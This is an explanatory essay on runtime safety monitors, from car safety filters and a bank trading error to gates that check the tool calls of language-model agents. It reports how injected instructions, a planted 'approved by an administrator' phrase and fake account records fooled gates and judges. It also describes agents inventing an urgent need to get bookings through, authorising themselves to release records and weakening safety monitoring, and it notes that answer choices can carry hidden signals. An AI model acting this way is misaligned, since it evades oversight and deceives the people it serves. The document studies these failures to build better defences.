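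Neither filter came with a proof. The paper states that any theoretical guarantee depends on whether the learned safety margin is valid, which the researchers did not try to establish. The network's estimates were sometimes wrong, so the smooth filter's safety record was unsatisfactory when it searched all possible commands for the permitted one nearest to the driver's. The researchers then restricted the search to commands lying between the driver's and the fallback controller's. This worked much better, but the correction is not always the smallest possible.

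The researchers also deliberately did not design the filter to withstand an opponent who was trying to cause a crash. Such an opponent could always swerve into a car alongside, so a filter that guarded against this would have made overtaking impossible. The study did not measure whether people would have turned either filter off, and its drivers faced no physical danger.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

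A trading error allows a direct comparison between commands that a human could not force through and commands that needed only a click. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of the bank's exposure from a client's order. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, the trader typed 58 million into the field for units of a share index instead of the field for their value. At about $7,700 per unit, this created a basket of 349 sell orders worth $444 billion.

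The screen made the mistake hard to see. The trader checked a field that normally showed the number of units multiplied by the index price, but a data feed was unavailable and the price had defaulted to −1. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected.

The order system had both hard stops, which the regulators call hard blocks, and soft warnings. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) reports 711 alerts for this basket, 65 hard and 646 soft. They all appeared in one window that showed 18 lines at a time. The trader did not have to scroll through them, and dismissed all the soft warnings with one click. A final window then showed the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

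| Stage | Value stopped | Value remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks on individual orders | $248 billion | $196 billion |
| 646 soft warnings and a final confirmation | none | $196 billion |
| Rejections on entry to the trading algorithm | $7 billion | $189 billion |
| Automatic suspensions during trading | $163 billion | about $25 billion |

The algorithm was designed to spread the sales over the day, which limited the damage. The trader noticed an unexpected position in another system, found the error and cancelled the orders about 14 minutes after placing them. By then the bank had sold $1.4 billion of shares, 24 times the intended amount. An index of European shares outside Britain fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the start of trading, and Citigroup lost $48 million. The two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million.

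The hard blocks worked as specified, stopping every order above $2 billion or 200 million shares. But the rule applied to each order separately, so a basket of 349 orders could in principle reach $698 billion without triggering the limit on value. A formal proof that the software enforced the rule would have been correct but would not have prevented the sale, because the harm depended on the basket's total, which no hard block covered. Citigroup's New York desk had had a hard block on the total since 2013, set at $4 billion at the time of the error, but the bank had not introduced it in London.

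Other gaps match the points where the proof depends on people. A hard limit on orders that were large relative to a share's normal trading volume applied to one route to the market, but not to the one the trader used. The FCA states that the same limit on this route would have cancelled every order in the basket. Staff had also relaxed a control that suspended trading in a share when its price moved too far. In March 2020, during the turmoil at the start of the pandemic, they raised its threshold from 5% to 15%, and they did not review it until after the error. At 5%, the control would have suspended more orders.

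This case does not show that soft warnings never work. These warnings were badly designed, and missing data kept the most useful one, about the size of the whole basket, from working as intended. The notices also do not count the smaller errors that warnings caught on other days. Even a block set at $4 billion would let through a basket 69 times too large, so a trading desk still needs a way to question unusual orders that are not extreme enough to block.

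Hard blocks suit this task well, though. Cancelling an order leaves the bank exposed for a little longer, but a trader can usually re-enter it within minutes, so a false veto does much less harm than a missed violation. The FCA adds that a block on the whole basket would also reduce the risk of deliberate abuse. A warning that the trader can override gives no protection against such abuse.

Citigroup also relied on people to watch the trading, and they did no better. The team that normally monitored these orders was on leave, and its replacement did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Another team reported the problem by email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders.

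### Do people take more risk when protected?

People who feel protected may take more risks, an effect known as risk compensation. The effect would have to be very large to cancel the benefit of a good monitor. If a monitor is always on and prevents 98% of collisions, people would have to get into dangerous situations 50 times as often to have as many collisions as they would without it. If the monitor is off in 5% of dangerous situations, the figure falls to 14.5 times, and if it is off in 20%, to 4.6 times.

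This calculation assumes that the monitor guards against all the extra danger. A pilot who flies lower because of Auto GCAS may also hit a mast missing from the system's map, so a smaller change in behaviour could do real harm.

In the British speed-limiter trial, Lai and colleagues recorded driving on ordinary roads for a month without the device, four months with it and a final month without it, covering 570,660 kilometres in all. The device greatly reduced speeding, and the distribution of speeds below the limit stayed the same, so drivers did not make up for lost time by driving faster where the limiter allowed it. They also reported fewer lapses, errors and violations, although they felt more time pressure.

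This is fairly good evidence against strong risk compensation for speed limiters, and weaker evidence about other monitors. The drivers were volunteers who knew that the car was recording them, and the researchers had excluded people with drink-driving convictions or more than two recent accidents. A speed limiter also restricts drivers instead of rescuing them, and someone who expects the car to brake at the last moment, or the jet to pull up, has more reason to take risks.

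Over-reliance is a different problem, in which people leave part of the task to the monitor and do not learn to do it themselves. *Safety with Agency* found a hint of this. The unassisted group's lap times improved from one session to the next. Both groups with filters were fastest while they had help, then slowed without it and ended slightly behind the unassisted group. None of these differences was statistically significant, and ten minutes of assistance left little time for dependence to develop.

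The speed-limiter trial lasted much longer, and its drivers largely went back to speeding in the final month, after four months of correction. They were no worse than before, so this is not over-reliance in the strict sense. But they were more likely than at the start to say that speeding would make them feel good. A designer should therefore expect a monitor to protect people while it is on, but should not assume that they will drive better once it is off.

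### What can be proved about a monitored human

For a human operator, the guarantee needs an end point. Suppose the plant starts in the safe set, and let T be the first moment at which someone switches off the monitor, interrupts a correction or selects a mode that the proof does not cover. Suppose also that, until T:

- every input through which the human can affect the plant either passes through the monitor or stays within the disturbance limits in the proof;
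- the sensors, the software and the plant behave as the proof assumes.

Then the plant stays in the safe set until T, whatever the human commands. The theorem needs no assumption about the person's skill, attention or intentions. If T never comes, the guarantee is the same as for a learned controller. In both cases, the safe set must exclude the harm people want to prevent, and Citigroup's limit on individual orders did not exclude it.

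At T, the backup controller could still save the plant, but the theorem does not determine how long this will remain true. In the car, a driver who switches off the monitor five metres from the wall at 1.5 metres per second and applies full throttle has about one second before a crash becomes certain. At 1.25 metres from the wall and the same speed, the driver has 0.04 seconds. Designers could allow the monitor to be switched off only when the margin is large, which would give a careless driver time to reconsider but would not stop a malicious one.

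The theorem also leads to a limit on risk. The plant can break the rule only if T comes or one of the other assumptions fails, so

P(violation) ≤ P(T comes) + P(another assumption fails before T).

This holds even if the two kinds of failure have a common cause. In the earlier illustration, operators had the monitor off in 5% of dangerous cases and the monitor failed in 2% of the rest, so the limit is just under 7%, close to the exact figure of 6.9%. Engineers can make the monitor fail less often with proofs, tests and better sensors. They also need records of how often operators had the monitor off when they needed it, which the published counts of aircraft saved by Auto GCAS do not include.

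## Which rules can be enforced on AI agents that use tools?

A language model by itself only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by giving it tools, which are functions it can call to send an email, transfer money or change a file. The model writes a call, other software carries it out, and the model reads the result before writing its next call. A gate is a monitor that checks each call before it takes effect and can allow it, block it or substitute another. The agent is the primary controller, and the mailboxes, accounts and files it can affect are the plant. A gate usually has no separate backup controller, because a blocked call leaves the plant unchanged.

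### Whose command does the gate veto?

A gate that vetoes an agent's action does not always overrule the person the agent works for. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) describes two runs of a banking assistant from AgentDojo, a set of tests in which attackers plant instructions in material the agent reads. In both runs, the assistant reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In one, it pays a supplier's invoice, and the supplier's account appears among the past transactions. In the other, an email asks for a payment to an attacker's account, and the assistant makes it. Blocking this payment would veto the attacker's command and protect the user.

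The gate can also overrule the user. In an example from *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026), an employee asks an agent to book a business-class seat on a 90-minute flight. The company's travel manual forbids business class on flights under six hours unless there is an urgent business need, so a veto enforces the company's rule against the employee's request. Without a gate, the booking tool refused the request and mentioned the exception, and agents often invented an urgent need to get the booking through. A gate that blocks the invented reason overrules the agent rather than the user, because nobody asked the agent to make it up.

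The difference affects how people respond to a veto. An employee who is refused business class knows about the refusal and can argue with the company or book on the airline's website, which the gate does not cover. A user whose agent has followed instructions in an attacker's email may not know that there was anything to block.

### Safety and liveness

A gate can stop a violation only if a particular action causes it. A rule divides the endless sequences of actions an agent could take into permitted and forbidden ones. The rule is a safety property if every forbidden sequence contains a step that breaks it for good, whatever the agent does later. "Never email private data to an outsider" is a safety property, and so is the rule that the car must never touch the wall. A liveness property requires something to happen eventually, such as a confirmation after every payment. No finite sequence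 of actions can violate such a rule, because the confirmation may still come at the next step.

Fred Schneider showed in 2000 that a monitor that watches a program and halts it at the first forbidden step can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that something bad never happens. In 2005, Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker showed that a monitor can enforce more kinds of rules if it can hold actions back and release them later. Their monitors, called edit automata, can enforce a rule that every payment must be followed by a confirmation. They keep each payment in a queue until its confirmation arrives, then release both.

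Holding a payment in a queue until the confirmation works badly for an agent that waits for the result of each call. The agent has no result to read while the payment is queued, so it may never reach the confirmation. If the gate releases the payment early, the money may be impossible to recover.

### The rules that a gate can enforce

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, works out which rules remain when a gate must decide on each action at once and cannot undo it. An effective gate has to meet two conditions:

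- **Soundness.** Whatever the agent proposes, the actions that take effect never break the rule.
- **Transparency.** If the whole sequence that the agent proposes is permitted, the gate lets each action through unchanged as it comes.

The gate may also ask questions about an action, such as whether the recipient is on an approved list. Ray's first theorem assumes that the answers are always right. It then states that a gate can enforce a rule exactly when the rule is a safety property and the gate has enough memory to recognise a good history, meaning one that has not yet broken the rule. (The rule must permit at least one sequence.)

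Half of the proof constructs the gate. When the agent proposes an action, the gate checks whether adding it to the history so far would still give a good history. If so, the gate allows the action, and otherwise it blocks it. The argument is the Simplex induction with good histories in place of the safe set. The initial empty history is good, an allowed action produces another good history, and a blocked action leaves the history unchanged. The gate is also transparent, because every beginning of a permitted sequence is a good history.

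The other half shows that a gate can enforce only safety properties. Suppose a gate enforces a rule that is not a safety property. Then there is some forbidden sequence of actions in which the agent could still continue in a permitted way after every step. If the agent proposes this sequence one action at a time, each action and those before it also form the beginning of a permitted sequence, so transparency requires the gate to allow that action. The gate therefore allows the whole forbidden sequence, which contradicts soundness.

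The memory condition follows because anyone could check whether a history is good by feeding it to the gate and seeing whether the gate blocks anything. Ray also proves that a gate can enforce only safety properties, even if it makes random decisions or substitutes actions. A good substitute can still make a veto less disruptive.

### A spending cap and a promise to confirm

One of Ray's examples is a limit on the total that an assistant may transfer to any one recipient in a day. The gate needs a counter for each combination of recipient and day. With a cap of $1,000, it would work like this:

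| Proposed transfer | Already sent that day | Total if allowed | Gate's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, $600 to Ana | $0 | $600 | allow |
| Monday, $500 to Ben | $0 | $500 | allow |
| Monday, $500 to Ana | $600 | $1,100 | block |
| Monday, $400 to Ana | $600 | $1,000 | allow |
| Tuesday, $500 to Ana | $0 | $500 | allow |

The blocked transfer does not count towards the total, because it never took effect. The date has to come from a trusted clock, since an agent that could supply its own date could start a new counter at any time. A recipient with two accounts would get two counters unless the gate could link the accounts to the same person.

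No gate can enforce the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. When the agent proposes a payment, the gate must allow or block it. If the gate allows the payment, the money has gone and the agent may never confirm. If the gate blocks the payment, it may have stopped an agent that was about to confirm, which breaks transparency.

Designers can often get much of what they want by instead requiring the confirmation before the payment, which is a safety property. Anand and colleagues' gate, MENTOR, blocks the agent from ending its task while it still has a duty to fulfil, such as making a booking. The gate can do this because ending the task too early is an identifiable violation, but it cannot make the agent book anything. To keep an agent from carrying on indefinitely, MENTOR stops blocking after a set number of calls, which was 25 in one benchmark, and the agent can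 then finish with the duty undone.

A deadline also turns a liveness property into a safety property. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) uses one for the rule that a self-driving car must move off within ten seconds once the light is green and the way is clear. A countdown starts when both conditions hold, and the car breaks the rule if it hasn't moved off when the countdown ends. But Ray's proof relies on a block leaving the history unchanged, and time keeps passing when an action is blocked. If the rule allows five other actions between a payment and its confirmation, then after the fifth a gate can block everything except the confirmation. If the rule allows an hour instead, the gate can only warn that time is running out.

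### Can anyone tell what a rule will do?

Once a rule is in a suitable form, enforcing it takes one check per action. Working out in advance what the rule will do can be much harder. Ray proves that for some rule languages, no program can always determine whether a rule could ever block anything. This is true of any language whose rules can raise and lower two counters and test whether each is zero. A rule in such a language can simulate any computer program and block an action only if that program stops, and no general method can determine whether a program will stop. The gate can still enforce the rule, but the rule's author cannot rely on a checking tool to detect a mistake that keeps it from ever blocking anything.

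A checking program can always reach an answer in a more restricted language, where counters only go up, rules compare each counter only with fixed numbers, and one recipient's counters never affect another's. A counter that has passed its cap stays above it, so the program can treat all totals above the cap as one value. For a cap of $1,000 in whole dollars, it has only 1,002 values to consider. It also needs to consider only one recipient, because any sequence of transfers that breaks the cap for someone still breaks it after the transfers to everyone else are removed. The memory the program needs therefore grows only polynomially with the size of the rule, though it may take a long time.

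This language can express spending caps, limits on how often an agent may act, and rules such as "log in before opening the file" and "send nothing after the user withdraws permission". It cannot express "refunds may never exceed sales", because that rule compares two counters. A gate could still enforce that rule, but Ray's method could not analyse it in advance. Even for rules the language can express, the analysis shows only that a rule can block something, not that it blocks the right actions.

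Some safety properties cannot be expressed in the formal language that engineers use to write rules. In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) consider the rule that a patient's record must never be able to reach a forbidden computer through any chain of open connections. They prove that no single formula in metric first-order temporal logic, a language for rules about data and time, can express this rule for networks of every size. Engineers could list every possible path in a small, known network, but the formula must also cover connections that the agent opens while working. The researchers therefore check locations with a separate program that searches the current network.

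### Who writes the rules, and what checks them?

*AgentSpec* (2025) introduces a rule language of the same name, in which people write each rule as an event, a condition and a response. The event might be a financial transaction, the condition that the amount exceeds some threshold, and the response that the user must confirm it. Ordinary code then applies the rule the same way every time. Ray classifies AgentSpec as the kind of gate the theorem covers, if the answers to its conditions are reliable.

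ProbGuard, from the same research group, tries to intervene earlier. Experts choose a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen, and define which combinations are unsafe. Software then counts how often one combination follows another in recorded runs and uses these frequencies to build a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the present one. While the agent works, ProbGuard uses the chain to calculate the probability that the agent will stay safe, and intervenes if it falls below a threshold. In one example, the robot is about to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The probability is 0.86, below the threshold of 0.9, so ProbGuard adds a warning to the model's prompt. The model can ignore this warning, but ProbGuard can also halt the agent.

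Wang, Poskitt and colleagues prove that, with enough recorded runs, the calculated probability is close to the true one with high confidence. Their driving tests would have needed a prohibitively large number of runs. They used 30 per scenario, so the guarantee does not cover those tests. The proof also assumes that the agent behaves like a Markov chain over the chosen facts, which is doubtful for a language model because its actions depend on the whole conversation so far.

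MENTOR uses a language model, Claude Opus 5 in the main tests, to translate a company's manual into temporal logic and constraints on the details of each tool call. Another copy of the model writes sequences of calls and labels them as compliant or not, and the translation is revised wherever it disagrees with the labels. Software then solves a game between the agent and its surroundings, as for a classical shield, to find which calls are forbidden and which would make progress. When MENTOR blocks a call, it quotes the manual and suggests a permitted alternative. Anand and colleagues state that agreement with the test sequences does not prove that the rules match the manual.

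| System | Who writes the rules | How it checks a call | What has a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentSpec* | Developers and users | Fixed rules | Ray's theorem applies if the conditions get correct answers |
| *ProbGuard* | Experts define unsafe states, and software learns the probabilities | A calculated probability against a threshold | A limit on the error of the prediction, given enough runs |
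| *MENTOR* | A language model, from a manual | Fixed rules, applied to labels from another model | Not the match between rules and manual |
| Kekatos and colleagues, recorded attacks | Researchers | Fixed rules, after the event | One of the checking programs |
| Kekatos and colleagues, evacuation planner | Researchers, from policy documents | Fixed rules and a list of suspicious words | A limit of the rule language, not the whole gate |

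Even fixed rules can depend on a language model's output. MENTOR uses a second language model to turn the user's request and the tools' replies into labels that its rules can use. In one set of tasks, an agent based on the small open model Qwen3 succeeded in all three attempts on 80% of tasks when GPT-4.1 supplied the labels. With the same rules and agent, the rate was 2% when the smaller Llama 3.1 supplied them.

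### Blocking an agent without telling it what to do

A veto affects the agent's next call as well as the current one, because the agent reads the refusal. Anand and colleagues tested MENTOR and three other gates on office and customer-service tasks governed by a manual. A run counted as a success only if the agent finished the task and followed the manual throughout. For the comparison with AgentSpec, they used MENTOR's translation process to write the rules. Progent uses a language model to write and revise rules during the task, and DynaGuard has a specialised language model judge each call. With Qwen3 as the agent, the share of successful runs was as follows:

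| Set of tasks | No gate | AgentSpec | Progent | DynaGuard | MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62% | 71% | 66% | 34% | 80% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 48% | 54% | 45% | 47% | 78% |
| Retail | 31% | 47% | 33% | 31% | 53% |
| Airline | 46% | 51% | 45% | 37% | 75% |

Much of the difference comes from the guidance a monitor gives the agent when it blocks a call. On the business-class task, AgentSpec blocked the forbidden request in 13 of 20 runs but did not suggest economy class, and five runs ended without a flight. DynaGuard once blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless lookups, because its model wrongly interpreted the manual as requiring the user's confirmation for each one. These were false vetoes, and the agent had no way to get the calls approved.

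With the larger Qwen3.6 as the agent, AgentSpec did better than MENTOR on the operations tasks, at 84% against 79%. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 67% of its airline runs with or without MENTOR. The weakest agents had the most to gain. On banking tasks from another benchmark, Llama 3.1 succeeded in all five attempts on 76% of the tasks with MENTOR and on none without a gate.

These figures cannot show how often MENTOR blocked legitimate calls, because runs that broke the manual and runs that never finished both count as failures. The figures also depend on how the benchmark scores runs. Anand and colleagues left one benchmark out of their main results after finding that its scorer ignored the details of each call. When Qwen3 did that benchmark's patient-registration tasks without a gate, 68% of the runs scored as successes had registered a patient with details that contradicted what the agent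 had looked up.

### Rules that depend on the past

Fixed rules based only on the type of action are easy to write but block too much. Kekatos and colleagues applied five general rules to recordings of completed agent runs, including 1,931 successful attacks on GPT-4o from AgentDojo. The rules required prior approval for risky actions such as deleting files, sending money or sharing data. At least one rule fired in 70.1% of the successful attacks, but also in 29.3% of the 123 ordinary runs. On banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4% of the attacks and 79.2% of the ordinary runs.

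The main reason is that an AgentDojo user gives one instruction at the start and says nothing more. No approval can appear in the recording, so the rule "no payment without approval" blocks every payment. This is partly a limitation of the test material. In τ-bench, a benchmark in which a simulated user talks with the agent throughout, the user gives permission before the agent changes anything in 52.5% of the recordings.

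A more specific rule did better by flagging a payment only if the recipient had never appeared as a sender or recipient in the account's earlier records. Compared with a rule that flagged every unapproved payment, it flagged 24% of ordinary banking runs instead of 44%, and 70.0% of attacks instead of 79.2%. This comparison included only 25 ordinary runs, so the improvement is five runs. Across 700 ordinary banking runs from many models, however, the specific rule cleared 75 that the general rule had flagged and flagged no new ones.

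The payee rule also shows how an attacker can exploit the theorem's assumption of correct answers. The researchers planted one line that looked like an account record, and the rule then treated the attacker's account as known in 94% of the banking runs it had previously flagged. After they changed the rule to trust an account only if it appeared in the reply to a lookup the agent had made, the planted lines no longer worked, and the rule flagged the same attacks and ordinary runs as before. An attacker who controls the lookup tool could still defeat the revised rule.

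These results measure only detection, not prevention, because nobody reran the agents. A rule fired before the final harmful call in 52.4% of the successful attacks and only at that call in another 17.7%. A gate could have intervened in time in both cases, but the agent might then have tried something else. The more serious problem is that the gate has to rely on a judge that makes mistakes to check conditions such as "contains private data".

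### What prevention costs

Researchers can measure prevention only by letting the agent react to the gate. Kekatos and colleagues did this in a simulation of medical evacuation. A scripted planner tried to send an urgent casualty's record to the nearest hospital. It did not know which hospitals were allowed to receive the record or who had to authorise the transfer. When the gate refused a transfer, it gave a reason, and the planner tried another hospital or asked for authorisation.

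| Over 400 simulated missions | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Missions that broke a rule | 77.0% | 0.0% |
| Missions that delivered the record | 100% | 85.0% |

The gate refused something in 308 missions, and the planner recovered and delivered the record in 80.5% of them, usually after two extra calls. It abandoned the other 60, in which no permitted hospital was within reach. These vetoes were correct under the rules, so the lost deliveries resulted from the rules themselves. That does not settle whether the rules were right for an urgent casualty, a question that also arose for the hospital patients whose treatment a hard stop delayed.

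The researchers also replaced the script with a small language model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, and ran 12 missions under each condition. When they planted malicious instructions, the model broke a rule in six missions without the gate and in none with it. Without malicious instructions, it broke a rule in one mission without the gate and in none with it. But the gate refused an average of 4.6 calls per ordinary mission, compared with 2.4 per mission under attack, so most refusals occurred in missions where the model was unlikely to do any harm. Twelve missions per condition are too few to estimate the rates precisely.

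ProbGuard's results show a similar trade-off between safety and task completion. On simulated household tasks, adding warnings to the prompt reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%, and the agent completed about 80% as many tasks as before. Halting the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 94% but reduced task completion further. In seven driving scenarios, ProbGuard predicted every violation. At a threshold that caused no false alarms, some warnings came up to 15.84 seconds ahead. But in one scenario, the warning at the two lower thresholds came on average a hundredth of a second before the violation, which is too late to be useful because it is less than one control cycle of the car.

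### Ways round the gate

The evacuation study also compared its gate with a simpler one that checked each call in isolation. The simpler gate missed six of nine attacks and blocked three of nine legitimate sequences. The full gate, on its stricter setting, stopped every attack and blocked nothing legitimate, and it made no errors on larger sets of randomised sequences. However, the same researchers designed both the attacks and the rules, so these tests provide little evidence of how the gate would handle attacks they did not think of.

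The researchers found some of the gate's failures only by trying to get round it. The rule about where a patient's record may go covered the tool for sending records, but three other tools could also put a record on a forbidden computer by creating it, copying it or writing a summary there. An agent could use any of them without triggering the rule. Ray's theorem does not rule this out, because it covers only actions that reach the gate. The researchers extended the rule to all five tools that can place a record and wrote a test that tries each of them.

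The agent could also call the tools that grant permission. It authorised itself to release a record and then released it. The gate allowed this because the rule required only that an authorisation exist. The gate now records who issued each authorisation and ignores any from the agent.

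## Where does verification break down for open-ended AI?

The agent that authorised itself to release a patient's record did not break any of its gate's rules. The researchers could repair the gap because the agent had a short list of tools and worked in a simulated world. But a general AI agent may write programs, browse the web and correspond with strangers. A safety proof for it would need the same five premises as the proof for the car: a model of how actions change the world, a rule that the monitor can check, a backup action that is always safe, control of every channel the agent acts through, and a monitor that the agent cannot alter.

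### A model of how actions change the world

The car is fairly easy to model because two equations describe it. Ordinary software is also fairly easy to model, since engineers define its correctness relative to a fixed, known machine, as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) points out. AI systems are harder to model because they act in environments that their designers know only in part.

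A commenter on Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* gives the example of a program that sends a series of ordinary requests over the internet and happens to trigger an undiscovered bug in an old database server. Proving in advance that the program is harmless would require the code of that server and of every other system the program might reach. Such a proof is harder still for an agent that emails people, because people, unlike the server, don't behave exactly as code dictates.

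For the car on a windy day, engineers allowed for the unknown by assuming a limit on the disturbance. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, suggest treating people in a similar way. The model allows each person a set of possible behaviours, and the proof must hold for all of them. This again leads to more false vetoes. If the recipient of an email might do anything a person can do, almost any email could prompt a harmful response, so the monitor has to block nearly all of them. If designers narrow the set, the guarantee no longer holds once somebody does something outside it.

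### A rule that the monitor can check

The car's monitor checks its rule with arithmetic. Dalrymple and colleagues call "harm" a vague predicate, because people can disagree about whether someone was harmed even when they agree on the facts. Even a less vague rule may require judging what a text means.

Kekatos and colleagues describe an agent that plans medical evacuations in a war. It requests the protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, amends the cargo manifest and orders the crossing. Each tool call is allowed on its own. But the manifest's free-text description mentions ammunition, while its cargo field still reads "cargo", and an aircraft that carries ammunition may not display the medical marking. To stop the crossing, a monitor has to keep track of the marking and the aircraft's position, and interpret the description. Fixed rules can handle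 the tracking, but they can't cover every way of describing ammunition.

Designers can replace a vague rule with a measurable one, such as blocking any message that contains a string of digits resembling an account number. That would catch many ordinary leaks, but an agent that learns which messages get through might start writing the digits as words. In discussing this problem, Dalrymple and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

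### A backup action that is always safe

Blocking an agent's call works as a backup only if leaving things as they are is safe. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) tests a shopping agent that starts with too much in the cart and must get the total below $50 before checkout at a fixed time. It can remove at most five items. A gate that blocked its remaining calls would leave the user to pay for everything still in the cart.

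Blocking an action midway through a task can leave the user worse off than if the task had never started. Suppose an agent sells a customer's shares to pay a house deposit due at noon. The sale goes through, but the gate blocks the payment because the recipient is new. The customer has now lost the shares and may lose the house too. To prevent this, the gate would have had to block the sale, which means predicting that it would later block the payment. In the terms of the Simplex proof, the half-finished state may lie outside the safe set, in which case no available action is safe.

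Dalrymple and colleagues note that nobody can safely disable a self-driving car's controller while the car is moving, so the car needs a trustworthy backup that can bring it to a safe state. For a task such as buying a house, someone would have to design a different backup for each stage.

### Control of every channel

An agent that can run programs can get around a monitor on its email tool by writing a program that sends the same message. Engineers can prevent this by cutting the agent's computer off from the network, but then the agent cannot do most of the work people want from a general agent.

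Even an isolated AI can send information through its answers. Suppose it may return only designs that a checker has proved to meet a specification. If 1,024 designs would pass, the AI's choice among them can carry log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, which could be a hidden signal to another program. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which defends the approach that Dalrymple and colleagues propose, suggests also requiring a proof that the solution is unique. The AI could then only give the solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit. This works for problems with one correct solution, but not for tasks like writing an email, which has many acceptable wordings.

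### A monitor that the agent cannot alter

The Simplex proof treats the monitor as a fixed program, but a coding agent may have permission to change files on the machines that run its monitor. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

Engineers can do more to secure this premise than to secure the others. They can run the monitor on a separate machine and withhold the passwords from the agent. But the monitor still has to read text that the agent and its tools produce, and if it relies on judgement, that text can influence its decisions.

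### What replaces the proof when the rule depends on meaning

For a semantic predicate, the gate needs a judge, usually a language model that scores how likely each command is to break the rule. The gate blocks commands that score above a threshold. A lower threshold misses fewer violations but causes more false vetoes, as a hypothetical judge with only three possible scores illustrates.

| Score | Share of harmful commands | Share of harmless commands | Ratio |
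|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 1% | 80 |
| Medium | 15% | 9% | 1.7 |
| Low | 5% | 90% | 0.06 |

If the gate blocks only commands with high scores, it misses 20% of harmful commands and blocks 1% of harmless ones. If it also blocks those with medium scores, it misses 5% of harmful commands and blocks 10% of harmless ones. If it instead blocks a random half of the medium-scoring commands, the rates fall halfway between, at 12.5% missed and 5.5% falsely blocked.

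The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, shows that the best way to use these scores is to block the commands with the highest ratios first and stop when the limit on misses is met. Ray, whose theorem on enforceable rules assumed a judge that is always right, uses the lemma to find the best trade-off for a judge that makes mistakes. Combining several rules cannot improve on that trade-off if they all use the same information.

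Better information can help a judge that is able to use it. Ray made 123 pairs of cases in which the agent took the same action on the same instruction. In one case the instruction came from the user, and in the other it came from the output of an untrusted tool. A judge that saw only the action would do no better than chance, or 50%. Given the context, a model with 7 billion parameters scored the unauthorised case as riskier in 96.7% of pairs. A model with 3 billion did so in 56.1%, and one with half a billion in 50%.

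Harmful commands are usually rare, as they are in a cockpit, so even low error rates can produce mostly false vetoes. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 commands, of which 10 are harmful, and the judge misses 5% of harmful commands and falsely blocks 1% of harmless ones. On average, it would block about 100 harmless commands and 9.5 harmful ones, so about 91% of its vetoes would be false.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
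|---|---|---|
| Commands | 10 | 9,990 |
| Blocked | 9.5 | 99.9 |
| Allowed | 0.5 | 9,890.1 |

The gate makes about 100 false vetoes for 9.5 correct ones, so fewer than one in eleven of its vetoes is right. For half of them to be right, the false-veto rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.1%. The hypothetical judge with three scores would make 999 false vetoes at the same miss rate.

The gate also doesn't provide much assurance. If its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten harmful commands gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The 5% miss rate is an average over the commands tested, whereas the Simplex proof covers every possible command.

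### A certificate based on past cases

To make a claim about future commands, Ray uses conformal calibration, which other researchers have applied to learned safety filters. The designer collects examples of harmful commands and sets the threshold so that few or none would have passed, with a correction for sample size. The guarantee limits the average chance that the gate lets a new harmful command through. It holds however good or bad the judge is, because the method can always lower the threshold until the gate blocks everything.

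The guarantee assumes that the new harmful commands are exchangeable with the examples, roughly as if both were drawn at random from the same pool. With n examples, the standard method cannot certify a miss rate below 1/(n + 1), so a 5% limit requires at least 19 examples. For an agent that proposes H commands, Ray divides the permitted risk by H. Keeping the total risk below 5% over 100 commands therefore means a limit of 0.05% on each, which requires 1,999 examples. A variant that calibrates on whole episodes avoids the division but requires the episodes to be exchangeable.

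Ray tested 23 judges on 97 ordinary instructions and 35 malicious ones. With a limit of 5% on missed malicious instructions, the method made every judge block everything. The small sample is enough to explain this, because Ray used half of the examples for calibration, which gave at most 18 malicious ones, and a 5% limit needs at least 19. With a limit of 10%, the open model Gemma 2 missed 1% of malicious instructions but blocked 78% of ordinary ones, so the gate could be useless even with a valid certificate.

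An attacker breaks the assumption of exchangeability by choosing commands that are likely to pass. Ray added a short phrase to the text the judges read, which claimed that an administrator had already approved the action. At a fixed threshold, this raised the miss rate of 8 out of 11 judges by between 20 and 60 percentage points. If an attacker can raise the miss rate by at most η, a certified risk of δ over H commands grows to

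δ + Hη.

With δ = 5%, H = 10 and η = 20%, the formula gives more than 100%, which guarantees nothing. A designer could compensate with a stricter threshold, but only after establishing an upper limit on η. Trying attacks cannot establish one, because the next attack may work better.

### Why blocking makes old data misleading

Designers often test a gate on recordings of an agent that worked without one. Ray shows that such recordings omit how the agent responds to being blocked, using two imaginary agents that behave identically when nothing blocks them. Each proposes a harmful command. After a block, one agent stops, while the other proposes a new harmful command, which the gate must also catch. The judge is equally accurate on both. No statistical method can tell the two agents apart using only the judge's scores and recordings made without a gate, so none can determine from such data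 what must be given up for safety.

The effect also appeared in practice when Ray ran an agent through 949 simulated tasks in which attackers had planted instructions, first without a gate and then with each of two judges.

| | No gate | 7-billion-parameter judge | 3-billion-parameter judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 45 | 30 | 4 |
| Calls blocked | none | 12% | 78% |
| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 24.3% | 18.0% |

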